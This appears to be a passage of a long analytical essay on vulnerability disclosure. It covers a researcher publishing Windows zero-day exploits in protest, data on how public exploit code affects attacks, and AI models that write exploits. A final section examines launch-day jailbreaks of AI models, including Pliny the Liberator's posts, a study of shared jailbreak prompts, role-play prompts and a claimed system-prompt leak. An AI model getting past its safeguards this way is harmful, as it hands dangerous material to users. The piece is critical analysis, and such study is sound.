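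This makes the case weaker evidence that withheld credit drives researchers to full disclosure. His earlier complaints about credit and bounties may still be true. While he was anonymous, he could safely make those complaints, but he could not have described his dismissal in detail without revealing who he was. However, he withdrew an earlier claim that Microsoft had sued him, which is a reason for caution about the rest of his unverified account.

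The publish-or-wait model shows why distrust about credit could matter to other researchers. Suppose that a vendor honours a finder's credit only with probability q. Even if there are no rivals, waiting is then worth

qC + pB,

while publishing is still worth C. With the original values, C = 10 and pB = 5, waiting no longer pays once q falls below one half. Finders who expect no bounty should publish if they have any doubt at all about the credit. The model exaggerates the problem, because finders can usually write their own account after the fix, whatever the advisory says, and concern for users stops many people from publishing an unpatched exploit even when they distrust the vendor.

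### Microsoft's statement and the response to it

Microsoft responded to the first six releases in a blog post on 27 May. It called the publication of exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and said its security teams were working around the clock to develop fixes. It also said its Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Although Microsoft didn't explicitly threaten to sue Naceri, many researchers took the statement as a threat.

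Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bounty programme, objected to the company's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure". "No vendor uses that term unless they want to call someone irresponsible," she wrote. She argued that publishing a zero-day wasn't ideal but that "Non-disclosure is far worse", and that threats from vendors drive researchers to it.

She is right that a secret flaw can be worse for users. If researchers sell it, the buyers may use it for years, and if they keep it, someone else may find it while the vendor has no reason to look. But users would be safer with a flaw that stays unused on one researcher's computer than with a public exploit and no patch. The balance between these dangers depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. In BlueHammer's case, the two other people Microsoft credited may have found it independently.

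According to Windows Central, Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst, wrote "good luck defending that in court" about any attempt to criminalize ignoring vendors' disclosure rules. Notebookcheck reports that he also pointed out that Microsoft had once hired a researcher known as SandboxEscaper after she published exploits without warning. Her hiring suggests another possible motive for such releases, since even a hostile one can show an employer the researcher's skill.

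By 3 June Microsoft had said it would not take researchers to court for publishing their findings, according to iThome. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft forced into policy retreat over rogue zero-day researcher Nightmare Eclipse* reports that the company also quietly removed wording that had equated uncoordinated disclosure with malicious behaviour.

Naceri kept publishing after both the apparent threat and the clarification. He had published six exploits before the statement and published at least 12 after it, starting with RoguePlanet within a week of the clarification. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed his account, and its competitor GitLab banned him. By November he was posting on GitHub again under another name. The effect on other researchers is harder to measure, because those who keep a flaw to themselves leave no public record.

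Others had also complained about how Microsoft treats researchers who report flaws. In 2024 ZDI, part of the security company Trend Micro, publicly criticised Microsoft for failing to acknowledge its report of a flaw that attackers were already using. In 2023 the chief executive of the security company Tenable complained that Microsoft's customers were "deliberately kept in the dark" about a flaw in its cloud service that went unpatched for months. Haifei Li, a researcher at Check Point, said Microsoft had fixed a bug he reported without telling him, and argued that coordinated disclosure "can't be just one-sided".

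These complaints make Naceri's story about missing credit more believable, but they can't confirm it. They also show that researchers and companies with a grievance can embarrass Microsoft in other ways. The Record describes all three as criticizing it publicly, not as releasing exploits for unpatched flaws in protest.

### Grievance or recognition

Naceri certainly timed some releases for effect. At least four of the 18 came out within hours of a monthly update or on the same day. With random dates, we would expect fewer than one to fall on an update day. But Burnel exaggerates in saying that the releases "almost always" followed an update within hours, since BlueHammer came 12 days before one and FastUnlock nine days after.

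An update day is a good time to get attention because the security press is already writing about Windows. It is also a good time to hurt Microsoft, which has just told customers that their computers are up to date and has no other update scheduled for at least four weeks. Naceri addressed his July threat to Microsoft, which suggests that revenge was at least part of the plan.

He also claimed to have passed up a lucrative sale. "I could have made some insane cash selling this," he wrote, adding that no amount of money would come between him and his "determination against Microsoft". He named no buyer or price, so nobody can tell how much he gave up. The million-dollar offers described earlier were for iPhone exploits, and an exploit that works only after an attacker has gained access to the computer may sell for much less. A sale would also have required him to keep quiet, denying him recognition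 and public revenge.

His earlier career suggests that money and credit were not his main motives. ZDI had credited him as halov since 2020, and in May a reader of Born's blog wrote that Google and Kaspersky had also paid him for flaws. He could have sent at least some of his Windows flaws to ZDI, even without a Microsoft account, but he published them under a new pseudonym that had none of halov's reputation.

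The pseudonym could still win him admiration. According to Barracuda's *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026), he seems to have chosen the exploits' names to be memorable and to express hostility to Microsoft. By late May, according to the same reader, someone had named him on X, more than three months before he identified himself. He may have come forward partly because he had little anonymity left, and doing so let him tell the story of his dismissal.

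There is no sign that he was racing a rival, or that he knew about the two other people who received credit for BlueHammer. His complaint about the missing name is clearly a dispute over credit, but he later put much more emphasis on losing his job and his right to stay in Germany. He could resent those practical losses without wanting to outrank his peers.

Anger at Microsoft therefore explains most of his choices better than status competition does, but it doesn't explain the exploits for Kaspersky, Avast, CrowdStrike and Nvidia products. Kaspersky is an especially odd target if Born's reader is right that the company had him in first place on its public list of thanks in April. By the end of August he may have wanted to keep the audience he had gained, or he may have lost faith in coordinated disclosure altogether. Releases against companies that had never wronged him are better evidence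 that he wanted to keep his audience than anything he did to Microsoft, but four exploits in one week are too few to settle the question.

Naceri also boasted about his later work. He said it took him five minutes to get from finding the FastUnlock flaw to breaking into an encrypted computer, and he blamed "total negligence" at Microsoft, his former employer, according to TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026).

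Dormann, one of his peers, was unimpressed by FastUnlock. He called it "sort of a neat code-free parlor trick" and another "semi-yawn-worthy" example of a known weakness. He also said that calling it a BitLocker bypass was misleading, because Windows has normally already unlocked the disk by the time the sign-in screen appears.

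## What published exploit code does for attackers and defenders

Attackers used at least three of Naceri's exploits, but most published exploits never turn up in a recorded attack. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws that received CVE numbers between 2017 and 2020. It found public exploit code for 6.5% of them and evidence of attacks on 3.7%. Only 1.3% had both, so attackers used about a fifth of the flaws with public code. About two thirds of the flaws they used had no known public code, partly because some attacks need none.

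The share of flaws with public exploit code depends heavily on what counts as code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) searched two common exploit collections and found code within a year for 4.1% of flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) counted proof-of-concept reports and found them for 21.1% of flaws.

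### The order of code, fixes and attacks

Researchers who publish exploit code usually do so quickly. Of the 75,807 flaws that Householder and colleagues studied, 3,164 had public exploits. The median exploit appeared after two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority took far longer.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* followed 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers later used, and recorded which of four events came first.

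| First event | Share of the 473 flaws |
|---|---|
| The vendor released a patch | 40.4% |
| The CVE entry appeared | 40.2% |
| Somebody published exploit code | 12.5% |
| Attackers used the flaw | 7.0% |

Where public exploit code existed, it came out before the patch in 24% of cases and after the first attack in 21%. Combining figures from the two Kenna volumes gives a rough upper limit on its role. If 35 of every 100 exploited flaws have public code, and the code comes before the first attack for 79% of those, it could have prompted the first attack on at most 28 of the 100.

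Exploited flaws with public code receive most of the attacks, though. Kenna's later volume found that they had almost 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. If the 15-fold difference is an average per flaw, the 35 flaws with code would account for about 89% of all recorded activity.

### Attractive flaws draw both sides

These comparisons can't show that publication causes attacks, because the same flaws attract researchers and attackers. Both prefer a flaw in a common product that gives them control of the machine.

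This preference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 flaws are attractive. Attackers use 40% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the rest, and they never look at published code. Researchers publish code for 50 of the attractive flaws and 100 of the others. Attackers then use 21 of the 150 flaws with public code (14%) and 38 of the 1,850 without it (2%). Flaws with public code look about seven times as dangerous, even though publishing the code had no effect on the attacks.

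Causation can also run from attacks to exploit code, since an attack in the news gives researchers a reason to write a proof of concept. Public code also makes attacks easier to detect. Most of the sensors in these studies recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern that somebody has to write in advance, which is easier with a published exploit to work from.

One remedy is to compare flaws that are alike in other ways. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, did this for 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers used 3.7% of all the flaws within a year, 16.5% of those with a published proof of concept and 37.1% of those with weaponised code, meaning an exploit built into an attack toolkit. The team then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature multiplies the odds of an attack when the others stay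 the same. Besides exploit code, the features included the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references in its CVE entry.

A proof of concept multiplied the odds of attack by about 4.5 (e^1.50, where 1.50 is the coefficient), and weaponised code multiplied them by about 7.4 (e^2.00). A flaw that otherwise had a 5% chance of attack would have a 19% chance with a proof of concept and 28% with weaponised code. Before adjustment for the other features, a proof of concept multiplied the odds by about 8, so those features account for much of the raw gap.

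The adjustment is incomplete, because two remote flaws in Microsoft products can differ greatly in how easy or useful they are to exploit. The model also records only whether code exists, not whether it came before the attack. That doesn't matter for predicting attacks, since published code can be a useful predictor without being a cause.

Kenna makes the stronger claim that exploit code helps attackers when it appears before the patch. Its later volume found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier in these cases. Kenna tested whether early code made companies patch sooner or made attacks easier to detect, rejected both, and said it had "ruled out all other hypotheses". But it never tested whether the flaws with early code were more attractive to attackers to begin with. When it repeated one comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap in attack activity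 grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. This makes the type of flaw a less likely explanation for the gap, but attractiveness still varies within that group. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold software for deciding which flaws to patch, though an outside firm, the Cyentia Institute, did the analysis.

### Earlier attacks, but not more of them

Two business-school professors, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, compared ways of disclosing a flaw. They combined 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms with details of each flaw from a US government database. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the study. The professors estimated, among other things, a firm's daily risk of suffering its first attack.

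Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure raised the risk that a flaw would be attacked, and that attacks spread faster and reached more firms. The total number of attacks stayed about the same because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slightly lower total.

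In the LSE Business Review, the two professors took the attacks' early end as a sign that full disclosure also gets defences in place sooner, since attackers abandon an attack that no longer works. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

The same number of attacks can do more or less harm depending on when they come, however. Kenna's earlier volume found that companies had fixed half of their vulnerable machines about a month after a patch came out, and 80% after about five months. At that pace, 100 attempts against random machines would hit about 50 unpatched ones after one month but only 20 after five. More of the same attempts would therefore succeed if they came earlier, unless full disclosure made companies patch a good deal faster. The study also covers the disclosure of flaws with or without exploit code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

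Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If that still holds, it matters more now, because the number of published CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

The launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026 was closer to an experiment. Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies then disclosed many more flaws because they had a new tool, not because attackers had become more interested in their products.

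According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the number of these companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. If each new public exploit had led to the usual number of attacks, that figure should have risen too.

The counts are so small that the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Attackers may also not have wanted the extra flaws, despite their high EPSS scores. Still, the result fits the study's suggestion that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws available. If so, more public code would affect which flaws they choose more than how often they attack.

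### Flaws attacked before anyone discloses them

Disclosure can't have caused attacks that began before it. The security company VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that 23.6% of newly exploited flaws in 2024, and 29% of the 884 in 2025, were already being exploited on or before the day their CVE entries appeared. Garrity reports 23.4% of 495 for the first half of 2026.

These are shares of exploited flaws, not of all flaws. The 2026 figure amounts to about 116 flaws, or roughly one for every 300 CVEs published in those six months. It can also include attacks that followed an exploit's publication, because researchers sometimes post an exploit before the flaw has a CVE entry.

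The dates behind such figures can be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, combined several public catalogues and at first found 458 flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure. They then traced each date to its source and found that one feed had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. That error affected 40% of their attack dates, and correcting it left 86 such flaws. Most of the remaining dates showed when a catalogue listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. VulnCheck looks for the earliest evidence, but it too may learn of an attack late.

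Secrecy also does harm when attackers already know about a flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe an older study that found 18 such flaws in data from 11 million computers. Attackers had exploited them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, against a few victims who had no warning. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 and many more people came under attack, but they could defend themselves.

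### Testers' tools in attackers' hands

Researchers also build their exploits into tools for penetration testers. Metasploit, the best-known free toolkit, packages exploits as modules that a tester or an attacker can run without understanding every detail of the flaw.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) checked which flaws attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. Sensors recorded attempts against 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module, compared with about 4% of all published flaws. Part of this gap must come from selection, because people write modules for flaws that are worth exploiting.

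The sensors also can't distinguish a criminal from a researcher scanning the internet, so some of the recorded attempts may have been legitimate, though Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of the activity. The sensors count an attempt even if it fails or the target doesn't run the vulnerable software.

Criminals get hold of security tools even when vendors charge for them. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating intrusions, lets a tester control a computer after breaking in. Recorded Future (2026) lists Beacon, Cobalt Strike's main component, among the software most often associated with what attackers did after exploiting a flaw in the first half of 2026.

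A tool for controlling computers after a break-in may do more for attackers than any single exploit, because it works with new exploits as patches make old ones less useful. The studies of exploit code don't measure this benefit, because they count attacks on each flaw separately.

### What defenders do with exploit code

Defenders can run a published exploit against their own systems to learn whether a patch or temporary measure works. ThreatLocker did this with FastUnlock on the day of its release. Such tests are particularly useful when the vendor's first fix is incomplete, as Microsoft's was for ShieldBreak.

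Published code also helps defenders decide what to patch first, even if they never run it. The median company fixes only about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, so it has to choose. Jacobs and colleagues compared two simple rules for choosing, using the attacks recorded in December 2022.

| Rule | Patched flaws that attackers tried to use | Attacked flaws the rule would have covered |
|---|---|---|
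| Patch everything in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Patch everything with a Metasploit module | 60.5% | 14.9% |

The Metasploit rule required almost twice as many patches, but it wasted fewer of them and covered more of the flaws under attack. If a module causes attacks, however, part of its value as a warning comes from the danger it created. The warning is entirely a benefit only when attackers would have used the flaw anyway.

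Exploit code also helps people write detection rules, which search a computer's logs for traces of an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that generates these rules automatically from public proofs of concept. For 33 well-known flaws, the first published rule appeared a median of 22 days after the public code. That gives attackers who follow new releases about three weeks to use the code before a rule for that flaw is published. If software can write a usable rule on the day the code appears, it could remove most of that delay.

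Kenna found that signatures came out faster when the patch preceded the exploit, and suspects that a surprise release disrupts the coordination between vendors and security companies. Exploit code can still help the people who write detections, because a researcher can give it to them privately.

The third use is to force vendors to act. Kenna considers this argument weak because companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code came before the patch and 53 days when it came after. But these figures measure how quickly customers installed patches, not how quickly vendors wrote them. Kenna also counted from the day the CVE entry appeared, so the extra ten days could be time that customers spent waiting for a patch. Testing the claim properly would require the date each vendor first learned of the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for that date in public records of 3,758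 exploited flaws and found it for none.

Individual cases suggest that pressure does work on vendors. Microsoft fixed several of Naceri's flaws within weeks, and Apple patched the flaw used in the unc0ver jailbreak in nine days. Users are exposed to attack until a patch is released, and those who never install it remain exposed.

### The argument over releasing attack code

In Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, Wade Baker, a partner at the Cyentia Institute, argues that public exploit code increases the volume of attacks and makes the most damaging kinds easier to carry out. The journalist Catalin Cimpanu, in an article on releasing exploit code for zero-days, writes that attackers often adopt it within hours or days, before people have had time to patch, and finds it odd that researchers who are supposed to protect users supply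 it.

Katie Moussouris, who objected to Microsoft's criticism of Naceri, considers silence far worse than publishing a zero-day. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* defends publication but also describes the harm it can do. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a defender's view from an Austrian university, says most people now accept coordinated disclosure of the details of flaws, which leaves the exploit code itself in dispute.

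Baker's strongest evidence concerns exploit code published before a patch, when users can do little to protect themselves, whereas defenders mostly use code published afterwards. A researcher can act on both arguments by waiting for the patch before publishing, perhaps with a further delay.

People disagree about who should bear the risk of slow patching. Publishing exploit code soon after a patch benefits companies that install updates promptly and can use the code to check their work. A small organisation without security staff gets little from the code and remains exposed for longer. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that the burden of disclosure in general may fall on poorer and less sophisticated people.

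A dispute in March 2021 shows how hard it is to decide how long to wait before publishing exploit code. Attackers known as Hafnium had been breaking into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The security company Volexity noticed an attack in early January, and Microsoft released a patch on 2 March. Researchers believed the flaws initially affected more than 100,000 servers. On 9 March, with most servers still unpatched, a researcher posted a proof of concept on GitHub. Microsoft took it down and drew a lot of criticism, according to Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?*.

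People routinely publish exploits for patched flaws, so the researcher had done nothing unusual. But seven days is a short time to update an email server, and Kenna's figures suggest that half of all vulnerable machines typically remain unpatched after a month. That was a good reason to delay the code, but a weaker reason for Microsoft to make the decision, because it owned both the faulty product and the site that hosted the exploit. When a vendor in that position removes code, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting its customers or itself.

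The removal could at most delay attackers who didn't already have a working exploit. Hafnium had one, and dozens of proofs of concept for the same attack later appeared on GitHub.

### When AI can write the exploit

Arguments about delay assume that attackers would need time or skill to write the exploit themselves. AI models are weakening that assumption. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mythos Preview can find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit from a short instruction with little human help, a task that used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

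A US government test called ExploitBench scores models that write working exploits on the share of attack goals they achieve. Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest publicly available models at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7, though their public versions restricted such high-risk requests.

When exploits become cheaper to write, publishing one does less additional harm, but only because users already face more attackers. Suppose 100 gangs could use a flaw, and their expected gains from it are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. If writing an exploit costs $10,000, half of them will find it worthwhile, and publishing a free one brings in the other 50. If AI cuts the cost to $200, 99 gangs will attack without any help, so publication adds only one.

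Defenders gain less from publication for the same reason. A company with a capable model can now write its own test for a flaw instead of waiting for someone to post one. Delaying publication also protects users less, which is partly why Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait after a patch. Kenna had praised that wait in its later volume because it gave companies time to update.

The figures for early 2026 don't yet show attackers using every flaw they could. Garrity counts about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, almost the same number as in comparable earlier periods, despite the surge in CVEs. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. The gangs in the example had unlimited time, but real gangs also need time to find victims, move through the victims'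 networks and collect the money. If those tasks limit them, cheaper exploits will increase attacks by less than the example suggests.

The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use did move in the attackers' favour, falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Faster exploit writing could explain this, but so could the surge in new flaws, which meant that a larger share of the flaws available to attackers were recent. Garrity also warns that evidence of attacks often arrives late, and criminals may not have had access to the most capable models during those months.

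AI has made public exploit code more plentiful and less trustworthy. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,480 flaws in 2025, up 16.5% in a year, according to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026). Much of the increase came from AI-generated code that was fake or broken. Such code wastes the time of defenders who treat a new exploit as a reason to patch, and probably of careless attackers too. An exploit tested by a known researcher therefore still has some value to both sides.

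Publishing an exploit before a patch is available remains the most dangerous choice, because it shows attackers exactly where the flaw is. Without the exploit or a patch to study, an attacker's model would have to search millions of lines of code to find it.

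## Jailbreaks of AI models posted on launch day

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate filters. People have been bypassing these safeguards since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2024 a jailbreak could appear within hours of a new model's launch. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* compared the scene to the early days of iPhone jailbreaking.

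Publishing a jailbreak usually means giving up less with an AI model than with an iPhone. George Hotz used up a scarce flaw when he released limera1n, his iPhone jailbreak. A model jailbreak is usually a text prompt, and if the company blocks it, a slightly different wording may work.

### Shared prompts in 2023

Few early jailbreakers were racing to be first. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites or included in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (about 79%) did so only once.

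Someone competing for rank would normally post more than one jailbreak, but only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over about eight months. This fits the small scene that one of Inie's interviewees described, with many people around it who took part only briefly.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence about motives than it looks. Someone who posted once may have wanted recognition but received none, and one person can use several accounts. Shen and colleagues also didn't search Twitter, where the best-known jailbreakers attracted their audience.

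Some jailbreakers avoided publicity. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, where OpenAI might notice it. They were saving the jailbreak, much as the Chronic Dev Team had tried to save SHAtter.

Most people weren't targeting the newest model either. On FlowGPT, a website where uploaders had to name the model their jailbreak was for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for GPT-4, which had been out since March 2023. Presumably most people wanted a jailbreak for the free version of ChatGPT.

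### Pliny the Liberator

The person most closely associated with launch-day jailbreaks uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. He took up jailbreaking in 2023 and founded a Discord community where people share their methods. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak prompt at 2:29 p.m.

For about a year and a half, he broke nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days, according to *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025). In August 2025 he did it to GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His announcement followed his usual format, opening with "JAILBREAK ALERT", declaring OpenAI "PWNED" (hacker slang for beaten) and the model "LIBERATED", and listing what he had got out of it, including material on malware and a nerve agent. It ended with "gg", short for "good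 game", which gamers type after a match.

Pliny also keeps an open collection of prompts on GitHub. By August 2025, the collection had more than 10,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

The companies have mostly tolerated him. In 2024 he told VentureBeat that they were "quite impressed" and that none had banned him, though he had received plenty of warnings. OpenAI banned him in April 2025 but reinstated him the same day. Later that year TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a profile on a personal website. The profile adds that he had no background in software engineering. Few bounty hunters get this kind of recognition outside their field, even those who rank high on HackerOne.

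### Freedom of information and personal victory

Pliny gives several reasons for his jailbreaks. He told VentureBeat he hoped companies would see that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and remove them "for the sake of transparency and freedom of information". He also thinks that restricting AI systems makes a future conflict between humans and sentient machines more likely. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a later podcast with him, describes "radical transparency" as the core ethos of BT6, a hacker collective that favours open sharing even when this conflicts with companies' interests. Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, interpreted another interview as raising the question of whether guardrails censor users as well as the AI.

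Pliny also defends jailbreaking as a public service that finds harmful vulnerabilities so that companies can patch them. This fits badly with his argument that safeguards are censorship, because patching a jailbreak restores the safeguard. If he wants the flaws patched, he could also tell the company before telling everyone else. BT6 distinguishes security, which concerns real-world vulnerabilities, from safety, so Pliny could answer that he wants companies to fix some flaws and give up on refusals. However, his launch-day posts are mostly about refusals.

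Pliny's third reason is competitive. He dislikes being told he can't do something, and describes each new jailbreak as "a personal victory" over the companies' resources and researchers. He competes against their safety teams rather than other jailbreakers, whom he teaches and supplies with prompts. Members of his community challenge one another, but he describes these contests as games.

The timing of his posts could mean that he wants recognition. It could also be innocent, since outsiders usually can't test a model before its launch and old methods may work on it immediately. His approach to GPT-OSS was basically the one he had used on GPT-4o 15 months earlier. Still, posting a week later would serve freedom of information almost as well, but far fewer journalists would notice. He evidently wants attention, though he might want it for a campaign against guardrails rather than for personal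 recognition.

A better clue is that his prompt for GPT-OSS contained his pseudonym, by Gülen's account. Everyone who copied the prompt also copied his signature, which he didn't need to include to be transparent.

Pliny may also have given up money. OpenAI launched a $500,000 challenge alongside GPT-OSS for researchers who reported new risks, and Gülen thought that publishing the jailbreak probably hurt Pliny's chances of a prize. But Pliny's method was old, so those chances may have been slim anyway. He has since turned down a challenge from Anthropic.

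In 2024, Pliny didn't believe that any government or contractor had tried to buy a jailbreak from him. He lived on contract work, including some red teaming (attacking a system to test it), so a reputation for breaking models probably helped his income. He also lost little by publishing his methods, because by his account no company had ever fully patched one.

A researcher gives up little by publishing a jailbreak, so a mild liking for attention or a mild belief in open information is enough to explain it. Publishing one is therefore weaker evidence of motive than giving away an iPhone exploit that a broker would have bought. However, Pliny doesn't publish everything, and he withheld a jailbreak in July 2026.

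### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, it has the same underlying abilities as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved users can access, plus extra safeguards against uses such as hacking and making biological or chemical weapons. Like other models, it refuses some requests itself, and separate programs called classifiers also check for dangerous content. In sensitive areas, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

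Within days, Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also published what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it is genuine. A real system prompt would serve Pliny's stated aim of transparency better than a recipe for explosives, because it would show users the product's rules.

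SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied the posts showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anybody had got past the safeguards to produce anything truly dangerous.

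Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic accepted that people can coax nearly any language model into continuing after it has refused. Under the usual, broader definition, this can count as a jailbreak, but Anthropic reserves the word for methods that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Its narrower definition focuses on the worst dangers, but it allows a company to say a model has not been jailbroken even while users are getting past its refusals.

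Psychological manipulation, one of Pliny's topics, would have been a poor test of the classifiers. It is not among the high-risk areas that VPNCentral lists, so the classifiers may never have been meant to stop those answers.

Pliny's experience makes it plausible that a second layer helps. In 2024 he said that the hardest models to break were those that limited user input or had strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. Earlier filters were much weaker. When Shen and colleagues tested three in 2023, the best reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by only nine percentage points.

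Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic's classifiers worked. Anthropic can see its own records, but it had just launched a product that depended on those safeguards and had a strong interest in finding that they had worked. A review of past use can also miss a bypass if it relies on the same classifiers that the bypass evaded. Pliny had a reputation to maintain and offered mainly screenshots as evidence.

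Some critics of Pliny the Liberator object to the publicity more than to the jailbreaks. A cybersecurity professional on Reddit called his exploits "slop" made from basic, outdated techniques, according to 0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits*. The critic feared that sensational posts would scare people into supporting rules that hurt open-source AI. That fear has looked more reasonable since the US government restricted access to Fable 5 soon after its launch, citing a possible jailbreak.

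A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog was also unimpressed, but for nearly the opposite reason. He said the jailbreak meant "not much" because he thought Pliny had needed all of his tricks, plus experience that nobody else has, so the vast majority of users couldn't do the same.

Both objections have some force. A jailbreak that uses an old technique still shows that a safeguard failed, but it is less of a discovery. The need for rare skill was a good reason to play down the Fable 5 claim, since Pliny described an elaborate process, but it would not have applied to his GPT-4o jailbreak, which anyone could copy and paste.

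### What a screenshot can prove

A genuine screenshot proves that some text appeared on a screen, but it may not show which model wrote it. Opus 4.8 can take over a conversation with Fable 5, so a user may mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for one from the stronger model. This could be how another model's answers ended up among Pliny's examples.

A screenshot also doesn't show whether the jailbreak made any difference. Shen and colleagues asked six models 390 questions on forbidden subjects, first without a jailbreak and then with 55 different ones. The models answered many of the questions without any jailbreak.

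| Model | Forbidden questions answered without a jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | almost 100% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | over 95% |
| PaLM 2 | 53% | 91% |
| ChatGLM | 60% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 48% | 95% |
| Dolly | 86% | 94% |

Dolly, an early open model, had little safety training, so a screenshot of it answering a forbidden question would be almost no evidence that a jailbreak worked. Some jailbreaks made models less helpful. For example, GPT-3.5 readily drafted campaign emails for a political lobbyist when asked directly, but refused when a jailbreak told it to play a character with other interests.

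A screenshot of a successful jailbreak can also be the result of luck. If a prompt works 2% of the time and somebody tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The screenshot would look the same as one from a prompt that works every time. To measure reliability, Shen and colleagues asked every question five times, collecting 1,950 answers for each jailbreak on each model.

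The accuracy of a dangerous answer is the hardest thing to check. Fortune (2023) warned that jailbreaks might yield "simply falsehoods". Even Shen and colleagues counted an answer as a success in their tests if it gave specific steps, whether or not the steps would work. When Hotz released limera1n, anyone with the right iPhone could run it and see whether it worked. Nobody can safely test instructions for a nerve agent that way, and publishing them in full for chemists to judge would also give them to everyone else.

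Verifying a jailbreak takes much longer than attracting attention with one. Pliny took four hours to announce a jailbreak of GPT-4o. Two weeks after Fable 5 came out, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without mentioning that Anthropic had already denied the claim.

AI companies could attach a digital signature to every answer, recording which model produced it and when. Researchers who find a jailbreak could then prove where an answer came from without relying on the company's word.

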